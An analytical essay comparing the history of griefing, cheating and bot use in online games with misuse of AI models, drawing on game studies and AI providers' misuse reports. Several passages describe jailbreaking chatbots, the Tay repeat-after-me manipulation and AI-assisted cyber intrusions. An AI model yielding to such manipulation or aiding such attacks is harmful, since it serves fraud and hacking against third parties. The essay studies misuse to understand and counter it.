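# What the History of Griefing and Cheating in Online Games Teaches About the Misuse of AI

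## Online games, AI services and how to compare them

In an online game, people play together over a network, each using a program on their own machine that connects to an operator's computers. Since the late 1970s, operators have had to deal with users who cheat, swindle other players or set out to ruin the game for them. Companies that offer AI models to the public now have a similar problem, because some people use the models for fraud, hacking and propaganda. The record of misuse in games is more than forty years longer than the record for AI, and fuller, which makes it a tempting source of lessons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is one of the more detailed documents on AI misuse and describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

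Roy Trubshaw and Richard Bartle wrote the first well-known game of this kind, MUD (for Multi-User Dungeon), at the University of Essex. Players typed commands and read descriptions of what their characters saw. A first version ran in December 1978 and a complete one in April 1980, according to *1980*, an article from the project *50 Years of Text Games*. "MUD" became the general word for text worlds that many users share at once. Massively multiplayer online games, or MMOs, added graphics and put thousands of players into one lasting world. Mein-MMO's *The History of MMORPGs* calls such a world "persistent", meaning that it carries on while a player is offline. "Virtual world" is a broader term that also covers places such as Second Life, which have no set goal and where people mostly build, trade and talk. In competitive shooters, small teams fight short matches that depend on aim and reflexes.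 Nothing on the battlefield carries over to the next match, but players keep their accounts and ranks.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Trubshaw and Bartle run the first version of MUD |
| 1990 | LambdaMOO, a text world that its own users build, goes online |
| 1996–1997 | The early graphical MMOs Meridian 59 and Ultima Online open |
| 1999 | EverQuest opens in March |
| 2000 | The team shooter Counter-Strike goes on sale |
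| 2003–2004 | Second Life, EVE Online and World of Warcraft open |
| 2020 | Riot Games releases the shooter Valorant, with an anti-cheat program that starts with the operating system |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 2025 | Anthropic documents a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out autonomous cyberattacks |
| 2026 | Anthropic finds the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated |

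### Griefing, cheats, exploits and scams

Griefing means using a game or virtual world mainly to upset or obstruct other users. For example, a player with a strong character might wait where newcomers appear and kill the same one repeatedly for no reward. In a game that permits killing, griefing is hard to distinguish from ordinary play. *Boundaries, Trust and Reputation in Virtual and Illicit Markets* (Fleet, 2019) distinguishes them largely by intent. Someone who keeps dying to different attackers may just be playing badly, but a player or group that keeps coming back to spoil one person's game is griefing.

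A cheat is software or hardware that gives a player abilities the game does not allow. The standard example is the aimbot, which moves the player's aim onto an enemy at the moment of firing. An exploit is a flaw in the system's own rules or code that users turn to their advantage without extra software. The security company NCC Group gives the example of some shooters in which a player can stand on a teammate's head and fire over a wall from an unexpected position. Some players call this cheating and others call it tactics, and the developer mostly decides which it is.

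Scammers deceive their victims without tampering with the software. In 2006, a player of the space game EVE Online ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, and took 700 billion game credits. The credits would have sold for about $700,000 on eBay, according to Marketplace's *Online gamers, don’t skip Econ 101* (2006).

### Clients, servers and models

Most online games divide the work between two programs. The client runs on the player's machine, draws the picture and sends the player's inputs to the server. The server runs on the operator's machine and keeps track of the shared world. Because players own the machine the client runs on, they can alter anything on it. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) calls this control the core vulnerability of online gaming.

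The main remedy is to have the server determine what happens in the game. If a client can report that its player hit somebody for 200 damage, a cheat only has to forge the report. In the safer design that NCC Group describes, the client reports only that its player fired in a certain direction, and the server uses the weapon and the positions to calculate whether the shot hit anyone. The server can also withhold the positions of enemies whom the player cannot see. Relying on the server makes a game less responsive, so fast games leave some of the work to the client.

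AI models reach their users in two ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and people use it through an account or an API key, a code that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. In game security terms, a hosted model takes the server-decides design almost to its limit. The user's machine holds very little worth tampering with, so an aimbot has no close counterpart. Users can still attack the model through its input, for example with a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An open-weight release is the other extreme, because the user holds the whole system and the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off.

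An account or key identifies a customer, but someone else may be using it. In one group of intrusions that Anthropic investigated, hackers stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm or in a way that breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas: hacking, fraud, surveillance, campaigns to sway opinion, the development of conventional weapons, the misuse of biology, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The term is broad enough to include distillation, which mainly harms the provider. It doesn't cover harm that a model does without anyone asking for it.

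### The dispute over generalising from virtual worlds

Social scientists have long argued about whether conduct in a game reveals anything about conduct elsewhere. Dmitri Williams, a communication researcher at the University of Southern California, named this question the mapping principle. A behaviour "maps" to the extent that people do it in a virtual space as they do offline, and Williams holds that researchers have to establish this case by case. One reason is that designers choose what people can do. Williams writes, in a passage that appears in the blog post *An endless map*, that conduct in virtual spaces is "governed by software as much as by laws ...". Another reason is that death in a game is only a nuisance, and a finding about risk carries over only if players feel the risk about as keenly as people do offline.

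The economist Edward Castronova made the boldest case for using games as evidence. *On the Research Value of Large Games* (Castronova, 2005) starts from the problem that nobody can rerun a society to see what would have come out differently. EverQuest, however, ran on 40 servers, each a near-identical copy of one world with its own population. In the game's early years, a seller's offer reached only the players in the same zone of the map, so traders gained by all gathering in one zone, and it mattered less which. Game theorists call this a coordination game and predict that each population should settle on a single place, and that different populations should sometimes settle on different places.

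In August 2001 Castronova asked players an open-ended question about where they would go to sell an uncommon item quickly. On most servers, 85 to 95 per cent named the same zone. It was East Commons on 27 servers, Greater Faydark on nine and North Freeport on four. East Commons was arguably the best site, so on the other 13 servers the market stayed where it had happened to form simply because players expected to find it there. On two servers for hard-core combat between players, agreement fell to 69 per cent, which Castronova attributes to the danger of standing where a crowd is known to gather.

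Later studies used records of what players did. Williams, Castronova and colleagues obtained 314 million transactions from EverQuest II. According to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, the game's economy behaved broadly as textbooks predict but fluctuated much more, with inflation of more than 50 per cent in five months on one server. *Predicting Real World Behaviors from Virtual World Data* (Ahmad, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the publisher opened a new server, its economy soon came to resemble those of the older servers. In *What Can a Videogame Tell Us About How Economies Work?*, Carlson stresses that such records have an advantage over surveys because players act without a researcher in sight. Players' behaviour in a game also seems to reflect where they live. In *Player behavior in the online game EVE Online* (2020),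 Andres Belaza and colleagues at Ghent University grouped countries by their players' economic and social behaviour in the game, and the clusters reflected real geography.

That last finding can also count against Castronova. Lehdonvirta, in *Virtual Worlds Don't Exist*, denies that a server is a separate society. Players talk on outside forums, play beside relatives and colleagues, and join guilds that migrate from one game to the next. The 40 EverQuest populations may therefore not be independent trials, because players could have voted for a marketplace on a forum or carried the custom over from another server. The objection is fair, but it probably weakens this example less than Lehdonvirta thinks, because copying between servers would push them all towards the same marketplace, and 13 of the 40 differed from the rest.

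A failed replication is more worrying. Johnson and colleagues compared guilds in World of Warcraft with street gangs in Los Angeles and concluded that the same mechanism explained the sizes of both: teams form to combine as many skills as possible. Ahmad and colleagues tried the same model on guilds in EverQuest II and got almost the opposite result. Their guilds fitted a model in which people join others like themselves, which the first team had ruled out. A finding that can fail between two fantasy MMOs can't be assumed to hold for an AI service.

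Criminologists object that games have no criminal law and so no clear way to tell crime from play. Fleet replies that code, licence agreements and terms of service do much of what criminal law does, and that code sometimes does it better. For example, EVE Online gives each player a private store that no other player can open, so burglary cannot happen.

Ducheneaut (2010) holds in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories* that where the mapping breaks down, it should be possible to explain why and allow for it. This is the most useful position for a comparison with AI. Comparing games with AI is also easier in one respect than the comparisons scholars fought over, because both are online services with accounts, terms of service and an operator who can change the code. Lehdonvirta even suggests that a given MMO may most closely resemble some quite different online service.

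### Six questions for each lesson

The differences most likely to break a lesson from games come out in the answers to six questions.

1. Whom does the offence harm, and can they see it? The victim of an aimbot is in the same match, can often tell that something is off, and usually has a way to report it. Many victims of AI misuse have no dealings with the provider. A Russian-speaking espionage operation in Anthropic's report took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed the read receipts so that the owners would not notice. Even an owner who did notice would have had no reason to complain to an AI company.

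2. What does the offender gain? Players cheat to win, to make the game easier, to annoy people or to get back at other cheaters, by NCC Group's account. Taking the fun out of it may stop a good many of them. It will not stop an extortionist or an intelligence service, for whom the better comparison is the EVE Online swindler.

3. What does getting caught cost? A banned player may have to buy the game again, sit through the tutorial and start without the old account's reputation and collections. A hacker on a stolen API key loses nothing of their own when the provider cancels it. Prosecution would cost far more, where the police can reach the offender.

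4. Who runs the software? What operators learned about cheats on players' machines bears mostly on open-weight models. What they learned about running a server bears mostly on hosted ones.

5. How much harm does one success do? A pilot who dies in EVE Online wakes up in a clone and pays for a new ship. In a single intrusion that Anthropic describes, the attackers took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Detection that is reliable but slow can serve a game quite well and still come too late for that.

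6. Where else can the offender go? Banned cheats can buy another copy or change games, and banned AI users can change providers or download an open-weight model. The game operator has solved its problem once the cheat plays something else. A fraudster who merely switches models is still defrauding people, so a provider's success and the public's can come apart.

### What the evidence can show

Evidence from games comes from designers' recollections and from game logs. The recollections explain what an operator tried and why, but they are one party's memory of striking cases, often many years later. Logs record what every player did but almost nothing about why, and they include false information supplied by players. Ahmad and colleagues found that a group of gold farmers in EverQuest II, people who gather game currency to sell for real money, always gave their location as Alabama or Antarctica.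 Game companies tend to release logs only under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can seldom repeat an analysis. The companies also keep the details of cheat detection secret.

Much of the detailed evidence on AI misuse comes from the companies whose products the offenders used. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified. Such cases can establish that something happened and how people did it, but not how common it is or what share of offenders gets caught, because the sample leaves out those Anthropic missed. The report's judgements of "uplift", meaning how much more harm AI made possible, have no control group to match Castronova's 40 servers. They depend on what investigators think the same people would have managed without AI.

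The same caution applies to the good news that only one of the reported cases, which concerned distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Safeguards may explain this, and Anthropic says that Mythos has a series of them against harmful cyber work. But offenders may also have preferred cheaper models or escaped notice. Anthropic writes that it disrupted every operation it describes on Claude, but we don't know whether the same people carried on with another model. To establish how common misuse is and how it is changing, somebody outside the companies has to count it, as researchers have begun to do for the market in game cheats.

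## Who the offenders are and how their numbers change

The best-known account of who plays MUDs comes from Richard Bartle, co-author of the first one. From November 1989 to May 1990, about 30 senior players of a commercial British MUD exchanged several hundred bulletin-board posts debating what people want from the game, and Bartle summed up the debate as the senior administrator. *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades* (1996) turned his summary into a model of four types of player and described how the number of each affects the others. In this model, the number of troublemakers rises and falls with the number of available victims.

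### Bartle's four types

Achievers play for points, treasure and rank. Explorers want to discover how the world works, including its bugs. Socialisers come for the company and treat the game mostly as something to talk about. Killers enjoy imposing themselves on other players, usually by attacking them. Bartle places the four types on a chart with two axes. One axis runs from an interest in the players to an interest in the world, and the other runs from acting on something to interacting with it. Killers therefore act on players, while explorers interact with the world. Most people lean a little towards all four types but have one main style.

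A killer in this sense needs to upset a real person. An achiever who kills a rival for the points doesn't count, and killers get little enjoyment from games where players expect to die soon and don't mind. The type is therefore close to the griefer. It excludes people who cheat to win and those who run bots for money.

The table gives Bartle's estimate of what happens to each group when one of them grows.

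| Group that grows | Achievers | Explorers | Socialisers | Killers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievers | No effect | No effect | Fall if the growth is massive | Rise over time |
| Explorers | Rise slightly | Rise | No effect | Fall slightly |
| Socialisers | No effect | No effect | Rise | Rise |
| Killers | Fall | Fall if the growth is massive | Fall sharply | Little effect |

Achievers and killers limit each other's numbers. More achievers attract more killers, who drive achievers out, which leaves the killers with fewer targets. The number of socialisers is much less stable. Socialisers attract one another, so their numbers can grow quickly, but they also attract killers, and even a small rise in killers drives them away. Explorers hardly react to other players. Killers avoid them because explorers fight with obscure tactics and often don't care about dying. A massive increase in explorers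 is the only way to reduce the number of killers without also losing other players, but few people are explorers by temperament.

New killers also appear slowly. A beginner needs to gain levels before doing much damage, and experienced killers tend to thrash the beginners, many of whom give up.

Bartle finds four combinations that can last. In a "gamelike" MUD, killers and achievers are in balance and most socialisers drift off. In a "social" MUD, the software keeps killers away from socialisers, whose numbers then grow. (The operators of Ultima Online eventually took a similar approach to its player killers.) A rarer kind of MUD has enough explorers to contain the killers and enough killers to make high rank feel earned. Bartle says commercial operators prefer this kind because players stay longest. The fourth is an empty MUD, where the killers have frightened everyone else off and left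 for another game.

Bartle had been more hopeful six years earlier, in *Who plays MUAs?* (1990). He wrote that when killers dominate, achievers quit or take up other styles of play, leaving killers "with no victims but themselves". The killers then dwindle and the achievers come back. The swing between violence and calm took around six months. In the gloomier 1996 version, killers who run short of good victims attack less attractive ones, and established killers leave only after a drastic fall in player numbers, "by which time it is usually too late to save the MUD".

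### An invented example

Invented numbers make the difference between the two versions easier to see. Suppose a MUD has 600 achievers and 20 killers. Every two months, 200 new achievers join and each killer drives out ten. The number of killers then rises by one for every ten remaining achievers above 500, or falls by one for every ten below.

| Month | Achievers (invented) | Killers (invented) |
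|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 20 |
| 2 | 600 | 30 |
| 4 | 500 | 30 |
| 6 | 400 | 20 |
| 8 | 400 | 10 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |
| 12 | 600 | 20 |

In the first two months, as many achievers arrive as leave, so their number stays at 600. That is 100 above the threshold, so ten killers join. The 30 killers then drive out 300 achievers while only 200 arrive. The numbers keep changing in this way until, after a year, both groups are back where they began. The number of killers takes six months to fall from its peak to its low. The rules were invented to produce Bartle's six months, so the match is not evidence for the model.

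Now suppose that killers never leave, which is an extreme form of Bartle's 1996 point. Their number stays at 30, the MUD loses a net 100 achievers every two months, and the last achiever quits in month 14. Victims leave in both versions, but the first MUD survives because its killers give up quickly.

### What griefers want

Bartle based his types on what he heard from veterans of a single game, and he warned readers that he was not a trained psychologist. Later researchers tested the types with surveys, and killers turned out to be less distinct from the other types than the model implies. *Faces of Grief*, an essay on the website of the social scientist Nick Yee, connects achievers with griefers through a shared desire for power and control. Scammers share this desire, since they enjoy gaining control of an unwilling victim's possessions. The four types also leave out teamwork, a large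 part of play in games such as Guild Wars. These tests did not cover the population loops.

*Defining grief play in MMORPGs* (Foo and Koivisto, 2004) compares what players and developers count as griefing, and divides it into harassment, power imposition, scamming and greed play. Greed players want a private benefit and have no particular wish to disrupt anyone. For example, a player might take every valuable item in an area where others have been waiting their turn. This spoils the game for the victims as much as harassment would, but a greed player would probably stop if the items were worthless, whereas a harasser would find another way to bother people.

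Most griefers see little wrong with what they do. *Deception in video games* draws on forum threads in which griefers described their own conduct, and reports mostly positive or neutral attitudes. About 15 per cent of these griefers said they used deception. Many offenders don't consider themselves griefers. *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture* (2005), a study of MMOs in Taiwan, found a few players who openly organised into griefing groups and many more ordinary players who griefed with little awareness of it and blamed other age groups for the problem.

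Anonymity seems to be part of the attraction of griefing. In *Players who play to make others cry*, Chen, Duh and Ng (2009) surveyed 200 university students who played online. Those who enjoyed being anonymous also reported enjoying all four kinds of grief play in the survey. The survey can't establish whether anonymity makes people grief or whether people who like griefing also like anonymity.

Griefing can also be a group activity with an audience. In *Spectacular Interventions of Second Life* (2009), Bakioglu distinguishes grief play, a way of playing a game, from griefing as a disruptive cultural activity. The Second Life griefers Bakioglu describes belonged to loose subcultures and said they caused turmoil "for the lulz" (for laughs). In a later article, *Negotiating governance in virtual worlds*, Bakioglu argues that such pranks had developed into political actions close to hacktivism,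 or hacking for a cause. If so, these groups don't fit Bartle's killer type, who mostly hunts alone and teams up only for short periods.

### Habitual offenders and bad days

Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends, found that Bartle's model of predators and prey describes verbal abuse rather badly. In the game, teams of usually five players fight matches of about half an hour, and one weak player can lose the match for the whole team. A group led by Jeffrey Lin, Riot's lead designer of social systems, went through chat logs from thousands of games a day and coded players' statements as positive, neutral or negative. According to Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* (2016), only about 1 per cent of players were consistently toxic, and they produced only about 5 per cent of the toxicity. Lin attributed most of the rest to "the average person just having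 a bad day".

On those figures, a habitual offender was about five times as abusive as the average player, but banning every one of them would have left 95 per cent of the abuse in place. Another figure from Lin also shows that most of the abuse came from players who usually behaved. GamesIndustry.biz's *Homophobia, sexism, racism reduced to 2% of League of Legends matches* quotes his post for the news site Re/code, which said that 87 per cent came from players whom Riot classed as neutral or positive. The other 13 per cent came from persistently negative players. That share is higher than the earlier 5 per cent, probably because this class includes more people than the consistently toxic 1 per cent.

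Lin concluded that the situation matters more than the person. He told GamesIndustry.biz that the same player behaves very differently in a normal match and in a ranked one, where the result affects the player's standing. In a conference talk, he said that severe toxicity was rare in any individual player's behaviour profile (Cummings, 2013, *GDC*). Lin's team also suspected that one player's outburst sets off others.

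I treat these numbers with some caution because they are a company's own figures about its customers. Zacny reports in *League of Legends' Formula for Best Behavior* that Riot's guiding assumption is "Players are inherently good", a belief that suits a business that would rather not ban people. I still expect the basic finding to hold for insults, because anyone can type one in a moment of anger.

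In botting, which takes equipment and patience, a small group can do far more of the damage. EVE Online's developer, CCP, had long fought real-money traders, who used automated accounts to collect the game's currency and sold it to players. On 22 June 2009 CCP banned a little over 6,200 paying accounts at once. *Unholy Rage* (GM Grimmi, 2009), CCP's own report on the operation, puts this at around 2 per cent of active accounts. The servers' processing load per user fell by about 30 per cent. The solar system Ingunn, which automated haulers had clogged almost round the clock, emptied out, and ordinary players found asteroids that the bots would have mined. The price of one popular implant nearly doubled, but trade across the whole market fell by only about 10 per cent.

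CCP thus achieved with one round of bans what Riot could not have. The comparison is a little unfair to Riot, because CCP counted accounts and one trader can run many. Server load is also only part of the harm. A graph of processor use would not show the credit card fraud and hacked accounts that GM Grimmi blamed on the same traders.

Bot numbers also depend on customers, which Bartle's model leaves out. GM Grimmi wrote that the traders would keep coming back as long as players bought from them, and they did. Almost a year and a half after the purge, CCP's *Raging on* reported that the company was still banning hundreds of accounts every week for botting and related trading. Kotaku reported more than 1,800 bans of botting accounts in January 2018, nearly a third of them permanent bans for repeat offenders. For February, CCP's *Security Update* (2018) lists 511 bans for botting, out of 1,882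 bans of all kinds. There may have been fewer bots in February, or CCP may have caught fewer of them. Ban counts depend on how hard the enforcers work as well as how many offenders there are, which matters a good deal for the evidence on AI.

### People who attack and misuse AI models

The people who tried to break ChatGPT in its first weeks look more like Bartle's explorers than his killers. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 who deliberately got language models to misbehave. They included security researchers, artists, students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried about what the models might do and wanted to expose the weaknesses publicly. Others mentioned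 professional reasons, or the attention a clever example gets on social media.

Inie and colleagues recruited the most active participants in open online discussions, so their sample was unlikely to contain many criminals. They acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview, and they define the activity they studied as non-malicious. The study explains why hobbyists attack models, but it can't be used to estimate what share of attackers are hobbyists.

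In Bartle's MUD, explorers help keep the number of killers down, partly by teaching other players survival tactics. The hobbyists' public collections of jailbreaks had a more mixed effect, because developers used them to find weaknesses but anyone else could use them too. One interviewee had received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into a craze.

One interviewee also drew a distinction that separates much of this activity from griefing. Provoking a chatbot into saying something rude hardly matters if nobody else sees it, the interviewee argued, but it does matter when the chatbot posts on social media and a user can make it insult other people. That is roughly what happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users, some of them organising on the message board 4chan, got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, in part by telling it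 to repeat their words. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. The raiders had no money to gain, but they got a public spectacle that embarrassed a large company. Of the AI cases here, Tay is the most similar to the Second Life raids.

Hackers who use AI are a different population. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

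The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but more of the work took place inside networks the attackers had already entered. About 560 accounts used the model to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others within a network), and these had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

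Guru and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI users are drifting towards riskier operations, but also say that better detection may have contributed. I think better detection deserves more weight than their headline gives it. They selected the accounts from a larger number of banned ones because there was enough detail to classify them. If investigators became better at spotting intrusions in progress, the average score would rise even if the attackers had not changed. Like Anthropic's case reports, the study can't establish whether the number of offenders grew, although Guru and colleagues say in their summary of findings that it did.

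The results on skill are less exposed to this problem. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28). The state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

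Would-be killers in a MUD had to earn levels and survive experienced killers, which kept their numbers down. The small gap between 16 and 20 techniques suggests that AI lets hackers skip part of that kind of training. It doesn't prove that beginners are now as dangerous as experts, because a list of techniques doesn't show how well someone used them. But nothing in these findings suggests that experienced hackers scare off beginners the way experienced killers did.

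### Whether offenders run out of victims

Bartle's model suggests a reason for pessimism about AI. The argument is that the number of players who prey on others in a game is limited because their victims quit, whereas people who misuse AI mostly harm people outside the service, who can't limit the misuse by quitting.

Some victims of abuse in games leave, but many put up with it. Players who persistently experience abuse are 320 per cent more likely to quit a game for good, according to a figure from Lin that Keogh reported in the New Zealand Herald. A survey by the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights organisation, found that 81 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 45 who played online multiplayer games had experienced harassment (ADL, 2020). Of those who had, 36 per cent said it did not affect their play at all.

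The departure of victims also limits offenders less than the argument assumes. It happens late, as Bartle came to think, and the game may fail too. Killers who leave an empty MUD move to another, so the loss of victims protects a game without necessarily reducing the total number of killers. It does very little about the bots in EVE Online, which depend more on buyers than on victims. It hardly applies to League of Legends, where most of the abuse comes from ordinary players. Many of them must also have been abused, so if they leave, the game loses victims and offenders together.

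The other half of the argument holds up better. The 832 accounts used AI mostly against other people's computers and networks, and a company whose data has been stolen gains nothing by cancelling its own subscription to Claude. In the invented MUD, this is like keeping the number of victims at 600 no matter how many the killers attack. Ten killers then join every two months, so there are 80 after a year instead of 20, and under the rules their number keeps growing without limit.

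Real offenders would run into other limits. Victims can repair their systems and banks can block payments, so the supply of easy targets may shrink even though nobody leaves. Criminals compete with one another for the profitable targets, providers ban accounts, and the police make some arrests. All of these limits take deliberate effort, whereas in a game the number of targets falls when fed-up players log off.

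The argument also doesn't cover every kind of AI misuse. Some of the examples that Inie and colleagues collected, such as cheating at homework, have no victim who could leave. When the harm falls on the provider's own product, misuse can follow the same pattern as in games. The raid on Tay ended when Microsoft took the chatbot offline, much as killers in a MUD run out of targets when the other players leave.

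Game companies also have a stronger commercial reason than AI providers to act, because abuse makes subscribers leave. Riot hired researchers partly because toxic players were driving others away. An AI provider may lose no customers during a wave of fraud, and may even gain some, since the fraudsters pay for accounts too.

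## How cheating spreads from one user to another

Jeffrey Lin suspected that one player's outburst sets off others. This is hard to check for insults, since nearly everyone is rude now and then. Cheating is easier to study because ban records show who was banned and when. Several teams have used these records to study whether people start cheating because others around them do. They agree that cheaters cluster together, but the reason is harder to establish.

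### Cheaters and their friends

Steam is a large online shop for PC games, owned by the developer Valve. Its members can list one another as friends, and its anti-cheat system puts a permanent, public mark on the profile of anyone it catches. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2011) uses data collected in spring 2011 on about 12.5 million accounts and the 88.5 million friendships between them. About 720,000 of the accounts carried the mark. Cheaters had about as many friends as other players, but far more of those friends were cheaters. For 70 per cent of cheaters, at least a tenth of their friends carried the mark, while nearly 70 per cent of other players had no marked friends.

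Blackburn and colleagues then examined the order of events by dividing the bans into four periods of 180 days. For each period, they counted the friends whom Valve had banned before it began, both for newly banned players and for a random sample of players who had no ban. The newly banned players had more of these friends in every period. This fits the idea that cheating spreads between friends, but the friend lists all dated from 2011, so some friendships may have begun after one or both friends had started to cheat.

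When the team checked the same profiles again in October 2011, another 43,465 players had been marked as cheaters. Their friendships had changed differently from those of unmarked players.

| Change between spring and October 2011 | Newly banned players | Players without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lost more friends than they gained | 43% | 25% |
| No net change | 43% | 39% |
| Gained more friends than they lost | 13% | 36% |
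| Made their profile more private | Nearly 10% | Under 3% |

Cheaters may have lost friends because honest players dropped them or because they withdrew themselves. One account went from 200 friends to none after its ban, and Blackburn and colleagues think it much likelier that the owner deleted the friends than that all 200 left. On a Team Fortress 2 server, players marked as cheaters in another game had only slightly fewer playing partners than everyone else, so other players were not shunning them much. The lost friendships also make the clustering of cheaters harder to interpret. If mainly honest friends left, the share of cheaters among the remaining friends would rise even if nobody new started cheating.

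### Why like befriending like looks the same

People tend to befriend others like themselves, which social scientists call homophily. Two players who both care more about winning than about the rules may become friends for that reason and start cheating independently. Shared surroundings can also lead friends to cheat independently. In the Steam data, 12.4 per cent of players in the Nordic countries were cheaters, compared with 3.9 per cent in the United States, and friends tended to live near each other. A Danish cheater would therefore have more cheating friends than an American one even if no player had influenced another.

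One common test keeps the friendships and the list of adopters fixed but randomly shuffles the adoption dates among the adopters. *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) applies it to people taking up an online service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 100 pairs of friends, both use bots, and that in 40 of those pairs the second friend started within a month of the first. If about 40 pairs still fit that description after the shuffle, the dates show no sign of influence. If only 15 do, friends started closer together than chance would predict. Homophily in the choice of friends can't explain the gap, because the pairs are the same in both versions, but the release of a new bot could, if it led both friends to start in the same week.

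Woo, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Contagion of Cheating Behaviors in Online Social Networks*, studied the Korean MMO Aion, where cheating was much more common than on Steam. On one server, the operator suspected 11,259 of 39,416 players (29 per cent) of using bots. Bot users progress abnormally fast, so their friends almost certainly notice. Kim and Tsvetkova (2020) report in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* that Woo and colleagues ran the shuffling test on the link between having cheating friends and starting to cheat, and that the result supported contagion.

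In *Identifying Spreaders of Malicious Behaviors in Online Games*, some of the same researchers tried to find out who passes the habit on (Ki, Woo and Kim, 2014). They called a character a spreader if it used a bot before its friends did, and an imitator if it started after a friend. Among 8,332 bot-using characters they counted 4,879 spreaders and 5,851 imitators, so at least 2,398 were both. The few spreaders with many imitators were often not the characters with the most friends. Spreaders averaged 34 trades with their imitators and 15 with friends who never took up bots.

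These labels depend only on who started using bots first. On a server where so many people use bots, a sociable bot user will have friends who start later by coincidence. Imitators were also far more active than other players, and people who spend that much time on a repetitive game have more reason to automate it, whatever their friends do.

A better approach is to study strangers, because players do not choose them. For *Bad Apples Spoil the Fun* (2016), Zuo, Gandy and colleagues recorded who played with whom on 1,283 game servers over 32 days in 2015. More than nine in ten pairs of players met only once. Of the players who had one cheating teammate, 2.7 per cent were later banned themselves. The share rose to about 26 per cent for those with two cheating teammates and was similar for those with three. For players who faced cheating opponents, it stayed below 3 per cent however many opponents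 cheated.

Players benefit when a teammate cheats and suffer when an opponent does, so this result supports imitation over retaliation as the explanation. But someone with two cheating teammates may well have joined a group of cheaters on purpose, so homophily could also explain it. Zuo and colleagues answer that influence also appears where people can't choose their company, and cite a study of US military academies in which each student who had cheated at high school led 0.37 to 0.47 others to cheat. That makes influence among gamers more plausible, but it doesn't rule out homophily in Zuo and colleagues' own data. Another objection, from Kim and Tsvetkova, is that people who play a lot meet more cheaters and may also be more likely to cheat for unrelated reasons.

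### Seeing a cheater and being killed by one

Kim and Tsvetkova designed their own study around that objection. They chose PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (PUBG), a shooter in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team is left. The game draws opponents at random from tens of thousands of people, so a victim rarely meets the same cheater again and can't get even by cheating in return. The victim can still take the frustration out on strangers, which Kim and Tsvetkova call "pay-it-forward" retaliation.

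The data cover 1,146,941 matches on a South Korean server in March 2019, with nearly two million players. The operator banned 6,161 of them, or 0.3 per cent, for cheating. Cheaters killed about 287,000 players at least once.

Kim and Tsvetkova used the order of deaths in each match to distinguish players who saw a cheater from players who were killed by one. A player counted as having seen a cheater if the cheater killed at least two others while the player was still alive. PUBG lists every kill on the screen, so an attentive player could notice. A player counted as a victim if a cheater killed them. A player could therefore be a victim without having seen a cheater, for example by being shot in the first minute, or could see a cheater and then die to an honest opponent. A stricter definition required the cheater to kill five others first, and counted victims only if they died among the last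 30 per cent of survivors, when losing presumably hurts more. Under both definitions, the researchers counted how often players started cheating within seven days of the exposure.

They built the comparison with chance in three steps.

1. They kept every match as it was, with the same kills at the same moments, but reassigned which player stood in which position.
2. They swapped cheaters only with cheaters, and in team matches they swapped players only within a team. A cheater who killed 12 people still killed 12, and friends who cheated together stayed together.
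3. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted how many of the shuffled versions contained at least as many cases of exposure followed by cheating as the real data.

Each shuffled version of the month keeps the same people playing the same matches but changes which players ran into the cheater. Heavy players still play a lot, so the number of matches someone played can't produce a false sign of contagion.

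In the journal version, Kim and Tsvetkova (2021) report that for players who had both seen a cheater and been a victim, only 22 of the 1,000 shuffled versions matched the real count, and none did under the strict definition. For players who had only seen cheaters or only been victims, between 9 and 95 per cent of the versions matched, depending on the definition, so chance could easily explain those cases. When they separated single from repeated exposure, only the combination of seeing cheaters at least twice and being a victim at least twice stood out under both definitions (13 and 10 matching versions in 1,000).

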